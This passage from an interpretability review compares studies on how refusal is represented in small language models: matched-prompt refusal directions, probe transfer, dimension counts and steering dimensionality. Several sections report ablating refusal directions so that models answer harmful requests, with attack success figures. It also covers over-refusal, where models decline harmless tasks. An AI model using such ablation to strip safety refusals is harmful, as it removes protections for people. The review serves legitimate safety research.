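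*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, dated November 2026, reports a case where a difference in means picked up content other than refusal. It compared Qwen3 1.7B's average activations before refusals with those before wrong answers. The cosine between their difference and the direction of a trained probe was only 0.46. The probe direction mostly promoted words that open a refusal, such as "As", while the difference in means also promoted words like "current" and "present". The paper concludes that the difference in means also reflects the topic and how recent the facts are.

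This warning is useful, but the recency words may come partly from the refusals themselves, since the model typically refused by citing its knowledge cutoff. The words became more prominent when the comparison included only questions about events after that cutoff. If they came only from differences between old and new questions, they should have become less prominent.

### Knowledge and safety refusals with matched prompts

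Matched prompts control for topic more directly. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 groups of four prompts with the same subject and nearly the same wording. In one group, all four are requests for a phone number.

| Reason | Prompt the model should decline | Matched control it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The number of an invented character in a novel | The number of the Library of Congress |
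| Safety | The number of a named neighbour | The number of the building's management office |

Language models designed and generated 600 candidate pairs of prompts meant to elicit refusals, and the team filtered the pairs and added controls. The team kept a pair and its controls only if all six models refused both prompts in the pair and answered the controls. The six models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each trained further on both types of refusal.

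For each type of refusal, the direction is the average difference between the activations of a prompt and its matched control, which removes whatever the two share. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, topic and refusal. A knowledge refusal is at (5, 2), a safety refusal on another subject is at (−5, 2), and harmless prompts on unrelated subjects average (0, 0). The usual method subtracts that average and gives the directions (5, 2) and (−5, 2), whose cosine is −0.72 even though their refusal coordinates are identical. Subtracting matched controls at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) instead gives (0, 2) for both, so the cosine is 1.

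In the real models, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. The team found similar values in two newer models, and 0.76 on a second set of prompts derived from XSTest. These values are well above the average of 0.42 between the two clusters in Gemma. Differences in topic may well have lowered the earlier cosines, but Son and colleagues also studied a different type of refusal and reported the cosine from the layer where alignment was highest, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of topic alone.

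They also split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a type-specific part, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosines. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, the part of each along the line midway between them has length √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.95 for c = 0.79. Even two orthogonal directions would have common parts of length 0.71.

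### What matching leaves in

Matching can't remove the feature that makes the model refuse, so the knowledge direction still includes the difference between invented and real things, and the safety direction the difference between sensitive and harmless ones.

The two directions could also align partly because both represent a change unrelated to refusal, from a person to an institution. Both controls in the example make this change, and the instructions for generating controls favoured public institutions for both types.

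Some knowledge refusals may also be safety refusals, because the subjects include surveillance, fraud and weapons, and a model might decline to find an invented person's private details for privacy reasons. The filtering checked that the models refused, but not why. Any overlap would make the types look more alike, so the similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 could be too high.

### Why the transfer is asymmetric

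Son and colleagues also trained probes to separate refused prompts from their controls. Probes trained on safety prompts were 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but probes trained on knowledge prompts were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. The gap appeared in all six models, and reversing the order of the further training didn't remove it.

They suggest that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, while knowledge refusal depends more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer. But the gap could also come from a cue that makes knowledge prompts easy to recognise. For example, if knowledge prompts differ from their controls by (1, 4) and safety prompts by (1, 0), where the second number reflects invented names, a knowledge probe can rely mostly on the second number and will then do badly on safety prompts. A safety probe has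 to use the first number, which works for both types. This is consistent with the probes' accuracy on their own type, which is 95% to 96% for knowledge probes and 82% to 86% for safety probes.

The probes also kept their original thresholds when they were tested on the other type. If activations for one type lie further along the shared direction than those for the other, a threshold can be wrong even when the direction is right. Measuring how well each probe ranks the new prompts, without a threshold, would distinguish a wrong threshold from a wrong direction.

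### Committing first, explaining later

Son and colleagues propose that a shared component leads a model to refuse and that the last layers determine the reason it gives. At the last layer, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two types of refusal separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

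To locate this split, they took the knowledge-specific part of the direction at the last layer and measured how far each type lay along it at each layer. The types stayed close together until the final layers, then moved in opposite directions. The opposite signs at the end follow from the definition, since the type-specific parts of two equally long directions are always exact opposites. Activations also grow with depth, which would enlarge a late difference. The difference was still concentrated in the late layers when they used reference directions from other layers, so the timing is not just a result of choosing the last one.

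Adding either direction to the activations of control prompts increased refusals, strongly in the further-trained Llama, moderately in Qwen and weakly in Gemma. In one example in the paper, the type-specific parts changed the reason the model gave for refusing, as the steering results of Joad and colleagues would suggest. Son and colleagues did not test whether ablating one direction ends both types of refusal. Their results support a shared way to induce refusal, but do not show how many directions must be removed to end both types.

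### Separate types of harm

Directions may also differ between types of safety refusal. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice were fairly similar, with pairwise cosines of 0.73 to 0.92. Earlier estimates ranged from around 0.3 for Winninger's topic directions to 0.89 for the refusal directions compared by Zhao, Huang and colleagues. The similarity probably depends more on the prompts, the baseline and the model than on a fixed property of refusal.

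An informal experiment on Llama 2 7B found cosines in between. It used only 20 harmful and 20 harmless handwritten prompts for each of five domains. The directions for weapons and cybercrime had a cosine of 0.63 with each other, and those for self-harm, privacy and fraud had cosines of 0.71 to 0.79 with one another. Between these two groups, the cosines were 0.32 to 0.37. Some of the difference may come from noise and from comparing directions from different layers.

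In the same experiment, three principal components accounted for 90% of the variation among the five directions. This is not a strong result, because five directions can span at most five dimensions. It also doesn't measure how the directions control refusal. The experiment did not test whether removing the fraud direction, for example, also ends refusals about weapons.

In a related test that did include an ablation, removing the direction for harmful requests made the model accept them, but it still refused to disclose things like its system prompt. This resembles the selective effects that Khindkar and Povarova found in Gemma 2 9B. Harmful requests and requests for disclosure seem to differ more than many types of harm do, although a direction estimated from harmful requests could also miss part of a mechanism behind both kinds of refusal.

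## Counting the dimensions of refusal, 2026

The angle between two directions shows how similar two kinds of refusal are, but not how many dimensions refusal has. Researchers have counted the dimensions in at least five ways, which can give very different numbers for the same model.

| Count | What it measures | What else can change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Components for a share of variance | How many directions describe most of the variation in a set of activations or vectors | The threshold, the variety and number of prompts, whether one subtracts the average first |
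| Decay of eigenvalues | How quickly variation, or a classifier's sensitivity, falls from one direction to the next | The same choices, plus where one draws the line |
| Largest working cone | How many orthogonal directions have non-negative mixtures that all control refusal | The search, and how well the weakest mixture must work |
| Independent directions | How many directions control refusal without changing one another's presence | The search, and how small a change counts as none |
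| Directions until control levels off | How many directions one must add or remove before the results stop improving | How well each direction was estimated, the type of edit, the judge |

The first two counts need only recorded activations, while the other three need interventions.

"Dimension" can also mean a single entry in an activation's list of numbers, as it does in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. In four models, ablation with only the smallest entries of a refusal vector had a relative attack success rate below 15%, even though these made up 45% to 60% of all entries. The large entries therefore account for most of the ablation's effect. But this is a count of entries within one direction, and it depends on the axes, which have no special status in the residual stream.

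### Variation among refused prompts

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared over-refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B. They produced over-refusals by putting alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as asking for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". They ran a principal component analysis on each group's activations and counted the components needed to explain 80% of the variance.

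Over-refusals needed substantially more components throughout the middle layers. Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal spans a higher-dimensional subspace and that no small set of directions captures it.

The number of prompts could explain some of this difference. The main text gives 48 over-refusals and 25 harmful refusals. Once we subtract each group's average, 48 activations span at most 47 dimensions and 25 span at most 24. If each group varied equally in every available dimension, 80% of the variance would take 38 components for the over-refusals and 20 for the harmful refusals. However, an appendix table lists 75 harmful refusals. With that many, sample size would tend to give the harmful refusals more components than the over-refusals, which is the opposite of the finding.

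The team also computed a separate direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions a single best direction captured.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Refusal of harmful requests looks similar in all three models. Over-refusal is clearly more varied only in Llama, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the other two models.

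The paper separates two meanings of "linear". Refusal is causally linear if ablating one direction meaningfully changes behaviour, and representationally linear if one direction summarises the group well. The paper argues that over-refusal is neither, but the causal half of that claim seems too strong. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction lowered over-refusals from 55% to 25%, ending more than half of them, however many components they span. It also lowered harmful refusals from 65% to 20%, so it is a poor way to fix over-refusal alone. A method that steers each task separately ended all over-refusals and left harmful refusals at 30%.

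### Variation among directions for different harms

Two earlier papers counted dimensions across categories of harm. *RepIt* (2025) reports that about ten dimensions account for over 90% of the variance across 21 categories. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 categories in Llama 3.1 8B and applied a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the probe directions. One component accounted for at least 95% of the total in every layer but one.

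A shared baseline may explain part of the lower number. Shah and colleagues trained every probe against the same ten safe prompts, so all 55 probes could have learned to recognise whatever was unusual about those ten. The SVD also kept what the probes had in common, which would dominate the count.

Another of their experiments suggests that harm takes up more than one dimension. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe for the same category. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%. The new probes also mostly shared one direction, though less strongly than the first set.

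Shah and colleagues then tested whether the subspace, which was good for detecting harm, also controlled refusal. Ablating all 55 directions in five layers changed the share of safe responses to JailbreakBench requests from 89% to 91%. If refusal had depended on this subspace, the share should have fallen. They suggest that the ablation left other aspects of harm in place, which fits the accuracy of the second set of probes. The ablation also acted only on the outputs of attention steps, so information about harm could have reached later layers by other routes.

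### Why variance need not track control

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), and the model refuses whenever b is above 2. The first number reflects the topic and has a variance of 100 across prompts, while b has a variance of 1. The topic then accounts for 99% of the variance, so counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of it gives one, and that dimension has no effect on refusal. If topics varied equally in ten dimensions, the count would rise to ten, but refusal would still depend only on b.

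The number of dimensions needed to explain the variance in activations depends on the prompts as well as the model. Winninger translated prompts into several languages partly because multilingual prompts produce activations that span a larger subspace. Adding French prompts can therefore raise the count without changing how the model refuses.

Using a small network trained to obey a safety rule, Nakamura showed that the directions that explain most of the variance in activations need not control behavior. Two versions of the training produced activation changes with the same effective rank, about 40% of the network's 128 dimensions. One version still obeyed the rule in every test case after Nakamura removed 80 leading directions, but the other obeyed it in only 10% of cases after 40 were removed.

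The same mismatch appeared in chat models. Nakamura measured how training changed the models' activations on harmful prompts, then removed the leading directions of that change. The dimension count here is the number of components that account for 95% of the variance.

| Model | Variance count | Refusal before ablation | After removing three directions | Directions needed to end nearly all refusal |
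|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17 | 99% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 96% | 54% | About 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 97% | 80% | 20, over a wider range of layers |

Llama has the lowest variance count but needed the largest intervention. Removing three random directions left refusal at 94% or more in every model, so the leading directions matter. In Llama, though, removing five directions left refusal at 92%, higher than after removing three. Nakamura recommends measuring control as a curve over the number of directions removed, instead of inferring it from the variance.

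Two estimates of the same contrast can differ in how closely they follow the directions of highest variance. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the difference in means between refusals and wrong answers had 96% of its length in the plane of the two highest-variance components, while the direction of a trained probe had only 47%. Keeping just those two components would therefore lose much of the probe's direction.

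The eigenvalues from Winninger's kernel method avoid part of this problem because they track a classifier's predictions instead of raw variation. Winninger notes that they could in principle help researchers choose how many directions to use, but that their relationship with performance was unclear.

### What centring removes

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average row of a data table from every row before computing directions. This step, called centring, can remove the direction a researcher is looking for.

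In the April 2024 plot that supported the single-direction account, each row was an activation from either a harmful or a harmless prompt. Subtracting the overall average moved all the points equally and left the gap between the groups intact. The result is different if each row is already a difference, with hᵢ from a harmful prompt and gᵢ from a harmless one. The average row is then

average of (hᵢ − gᵢ) = (average of hᵢ) − (average of gᵢ) = r

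so centring subtracts the difference in means from every row. Labunets gives the same identity for a table in which each row is a harmful activation minus the harmless average.

For example, the differences (5, 2), (5, 0) and (5, −2) have an average of (5, 0). SVD, which does no centring, finds (1, 0) as the leading direction. PCA first subtracts the average, leaving (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, −2), so it finds (0, 1). If refusal depends only on the first number, ablating the SVD direction removes refusal, while ablating the PCA direction has no effect on it.

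The two methods sometimes agree. The differences (8, 0), (2, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1) also average to (5, 0), but here PCA finds the same direction as the average, (1, 0), because the differences vary most along that axis. PCA can therefore find a refusal direction if some harmful prompts activate it much more strongly than others.

Centring can also greatly change the count. When Nakamura subtracted the average change from each table, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance rose from 12–17 to 76–80. That average mostly reflected a change shared by harmful and harmless prompts, so it wasn't a refusal direction, but subtracting the harmful prompts' own average can still remove the refusal signal. Subtracting only the average change on harmless prompts can make the signal easier to find. It raised the cosine between the leading direction and the difference in means from 0.18–0.39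 to 0.50–0.86.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues based their October 2026 count on control. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if a t-dimensional subspace is enough to reliably induce and suppress it and a smaller one is not. If S(k) is the score with k dimensions, they expect two patterns:

- **Monotonic gain.** S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k below t, so adding dimensions never makes control worse.
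- **Saturation.** S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k from t upwards, so further dimensions add little or nothing.

Both patterns must hold for addition and for ablation. For each response, let M be 1 if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let Q be 1 if it is coherent and 0 otherwise. The scores are

addition score = average of M × Q

ablation score = average of (1 − M) × Q

Suppose that after ablation, 100 responses consist of 70 coherent answers, 20 pieces of gibberish and 10 coherent refusals. The ablation score is 70%, because it counts only the coherent answers. Counting everything that isn't a refusal would give 90%.

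The next table applies the definition to two invented series of scores. For simplicity, assume that addition and ablation give the same numbers.

| Invented series | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | Steering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 91% | 92% | 91% | 92% | 1 |
| Rising | 40% | 65% | 90% | 91% | 3 |

A behaviour counts as one-dimensional only if control is reliable as well as stable, so a series that stayed flat at 10% would not qualify. Wang and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "reliable" or for "little" improvement. They tested 50 queries per setting, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, and a small benefit from a second dimension could easily go unnoticed.

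Monotonic gain is also easier to achieve with addition than with ablation. In addition, a researcher can give any extra direction a weight of zero, so a thorough search over weights should do no worse with more directions. Ablation removes every direction in the subspace, and removing each extra one can damage the generated text.

### Two contrasts and four test settings

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They built subspaces from two tables of 200 activation differences each. For safety refusal, each row was the activation for a harmful prompt minus the activation for a harmless one. For what they call refusal in general contexts, each row was the difference between the activations for a refusing and an affirmative response to the same harmless query, read at the last token of each response.

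From each table, they extracted one, two, three or five directions using K-means, PCA and SVD. K-means sorts the rows into k groups and uses the average of each group as a direction. With one group, this is the difference in means. PCA uses the leading components after centring the rows, while SVD uses them without centring. The K-means directions may not be orthogonal, but the projection formula accounts for this, so ablation removes the whole subspace they span.

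For addition, the team used a validation set to choose the layer and the weights, then tried to make the models refuse 50 harmless queries. For ablation, they used a fixed block of middle layers and tested four settings.

| Query | Added instruction |
|---|---|
| Harmful | None |
| Harmful | Refuse harmful requests |
| Harmful | Refuse every request |
| Harmless | Refuse every request |

The team sampled three responses to each query, and another language model judged whether each response was coherent and whether it refused. The judge's instructions are slightly inconsistent. One part allows it to reject a response that contains no relevant information, which could include a very short refusal, while another limits rejection to repetition and incoherence. Rejecting short refusals could lower the addition scores a little.

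### One dimension for safety refusal

With the harmful–harmless contrast, one direction induced refusal nearly as well as several in both models. Ablating one direction also suppressed refusal of harmful queries, whether or not the models were instructed to refuse them. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety refusal can be steered along one dimension, which agrees with the 2024 result.

Ablating the same subspaces had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse every request. The results may differ because only the instruction to refuse harmful requests requires the model to recognise harm. Ablation may weaken that recognition, so that the model no longer applies the instruction.

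All three constructions worked in Qwen. In Llama, Wang and colleagues report effective control with K-means and SVD but not PCA. We would expect this if PCA's centring had removed the useful direction.

The paper takes the success of several constructions as evidence that distinct directions can give comparable control, but K-means and SVD may have found practically the same direction. When the average dominates a table of differences, the leading SVD direction is almost the same as the average. The PCA direction in Qwen is more likely to be distinct, but the paper gives no angles between the directions. The experiment shows that the methods are fairly interchangeable. Evidence that distinct directions are interchangeable comes mainly from the 2025 cone search.

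In Qwen, ablating three or five dimensions began to make the text incoherent, and the score fell. Strictly, this violates saturation, but it doesn't suggest that safety refusal needs more than one dimension.

### What a success or failure can establish

Steering dimensionality is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that controls a behaviour, and an experiment can test only a few of the possible subspaces. Finding a single direction that controls the behaviour shows that the dimensionality is one, regardless of what other directions exist. But a failure with five directions rules out only the subspace tested, and a better single direction might still work.

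Wang and colleagues suppressed refusals in Llama 3.1 8B with one direction, found by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts. Nakamura removed three directions found by contrasting the same chat model with its base model, and lowered refusal only to 80%. Both intervened on middle layers. A researcher with only the second contrast could easily have concluded that refusal in Llama has many dimensions.

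The one-dimensional result for safety refusal is better supported than the result for general contexts, where Wang and colleagues found that five dimensions did not reliably control refusal. In Llama, K-means subspaces stopped getting better at inducing refusal after about three dimensions, and ablation remained ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed how the model refused but made the text substantially less coherent.

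### Refusal or the text of a refusal?

Wang and colleagues take the general-context result as a sign that refusal has a richer geometry outside safety. But they changed both the kind of refusal and the kind of contrast.

| Contrast used to find the subspace | Effect of ablation on refusal of harmful queries | Effect of ablation on refusal by instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts | One direction suppresses it | Little |
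| Refusing and affirmative responses | Ineffective in Llama, incoherent text in Qwen | Ineffective in Llama, incoherent text in Qwen |
| The same prompts with and without an instruction to refuse | Not tested | Not tested |

The Llama result on harmful queries is the strongest reason to suspect the contrast used to find the directions. One direction is known to suppress these refusals in that model, but five directions from response text did not. At least in this setting, the five failed because of the subspace they span, not because refusal requires more dimensions.

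The position of the activations may explain this. At the last token of "I cannot help with that", the model has already refused. An activation there may represent that the preceding text is a refusal, which may not be what caused the model to refuse. Adding such a direction could still make the model refuse, because it would continue as if it were already refusing, but removing the direction would leave the original cause in place.

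Contrasts built from prompts have given more control over some refusals unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues used a prompt-based direction to stop many refusals that cited missing abilities or information. Khindkar and Povarova found that, in Gemma 2 9B, the direction for questions about the model itself had a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the ordinary difference in means, but ablating its matching latents still stopped most refusals of those questions. Neither team tested an explicit instruction to refuse, so these results don't contradict Wang and colleagues, but they make it less likely that all non-safety refusal resists simple interventions.

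Another problem is that the instruction tells the model in several ways to refuse everything, so ablation counts as a success only if the model stops following the instruction. This may require disrupting instruction following in general, which would fit the incoherent text in Qwen. A useful control would check whether the ablated model still follows another blanket instruction, such as to answer every question in French. If it doesn't, the subspace isn't specific to refusal.

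"General contexts" is also broader than what the ablation tests covered, which included no incomplete questions, impossible tasks or gaps in the model's knowledge. The safest conclusion is that the subspaces Wang and colleagues extracted did not reliably stop two small models from obeying an instruction to refuse. Researchers could test whether such refusals need more dimensions by running the same harmless prompts with and without the instruction and comparing the activations just before the model responds.

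### Why Qwen 3 seemed to need more directions

Three months earlier, Winninger had found that one direction was not enough for safety refusal in the larger Qwen 3 models. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Winninger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen 3 from 1.7B to 14B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes, in Qwen 3 |
| Edit | Removes the whole subspace while the model runs | Changes the weights, removing later directions only in part |
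| Layers | A fixed block in the middle | Chosen by how well a classifier detects harm |
| Successful response | Coherent and not a refusal | Contains harmful information |

Removing just one direction was effective in the smallest Qwen 3 model, so the conflict is mainly about the larger Qwen 3 models. Size alone doesn't explain it, since Llama 3.1 8B is about as large as Qwen 3 8B. Differences in safety training could explain it, but neither experiment tested this.

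Winninger observed that Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it will eventually refuse, and that a refusal may become visible only after a thousand tokens. Both teams took their activations for safety refusal from the end of the prompt, which in Wang and colleagues' models is just before the refusal begins. In a reasoning model, a direction from that position may fit the later decision badly. Reasoning doesn't rule out controlling refusal along one direction, however, because another team had already used a single direction to raise attack success to 91% in Qwen 3 14B.

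Winninger's edit only partly removes the later directions, so removing "five directions" can mean much less than removing a five-dimensional subspace. It also changes the weights only in selected layers, which leaves in place whatever the other layers add along those directions, whereas Wang and colleagues remove the accumulated component directly from the activations. A weaker edit along the first direction would make additional directions look more useful.

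Winninger chose layers by classifier accuracy, which may have missed the layers where an edit best controls refusal. Nakamura's results for Llama also show that the number of directions needed can depend on the range of layers edited.

Winninger describes a small Llama model that, when asked how to hack into a bank, writes a program that does little more than print cheerful messages. Wang and colleagues would count this as a successful ablation because the model answered coherently, but Winninger would count it as a failure because the answer is useless. Scoring the same responses under both rules would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in scoring.

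The count can also differ between ablating directions and adding them. In Qwen 3 8B, ablation kept improving as more directions were removed, up to five, like the rising invented series, but only the first direction clearly induced refusal when added. Wang and colleagues' definition requires both interventions to level off at the same dimension, so these results don't give Qwen 3 8B a steering dimensionality of five.

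The most plausible explanations are the model's reasoning and a poor match between the first direction, the edit and the layers. Running Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen 3 8B with reasoning on and then off would help separate them. If one direction worked only with reasoning off, the next step would be to estimate a new direction at the end of the reasoning before concluding that refusal in the model has more dimensions.
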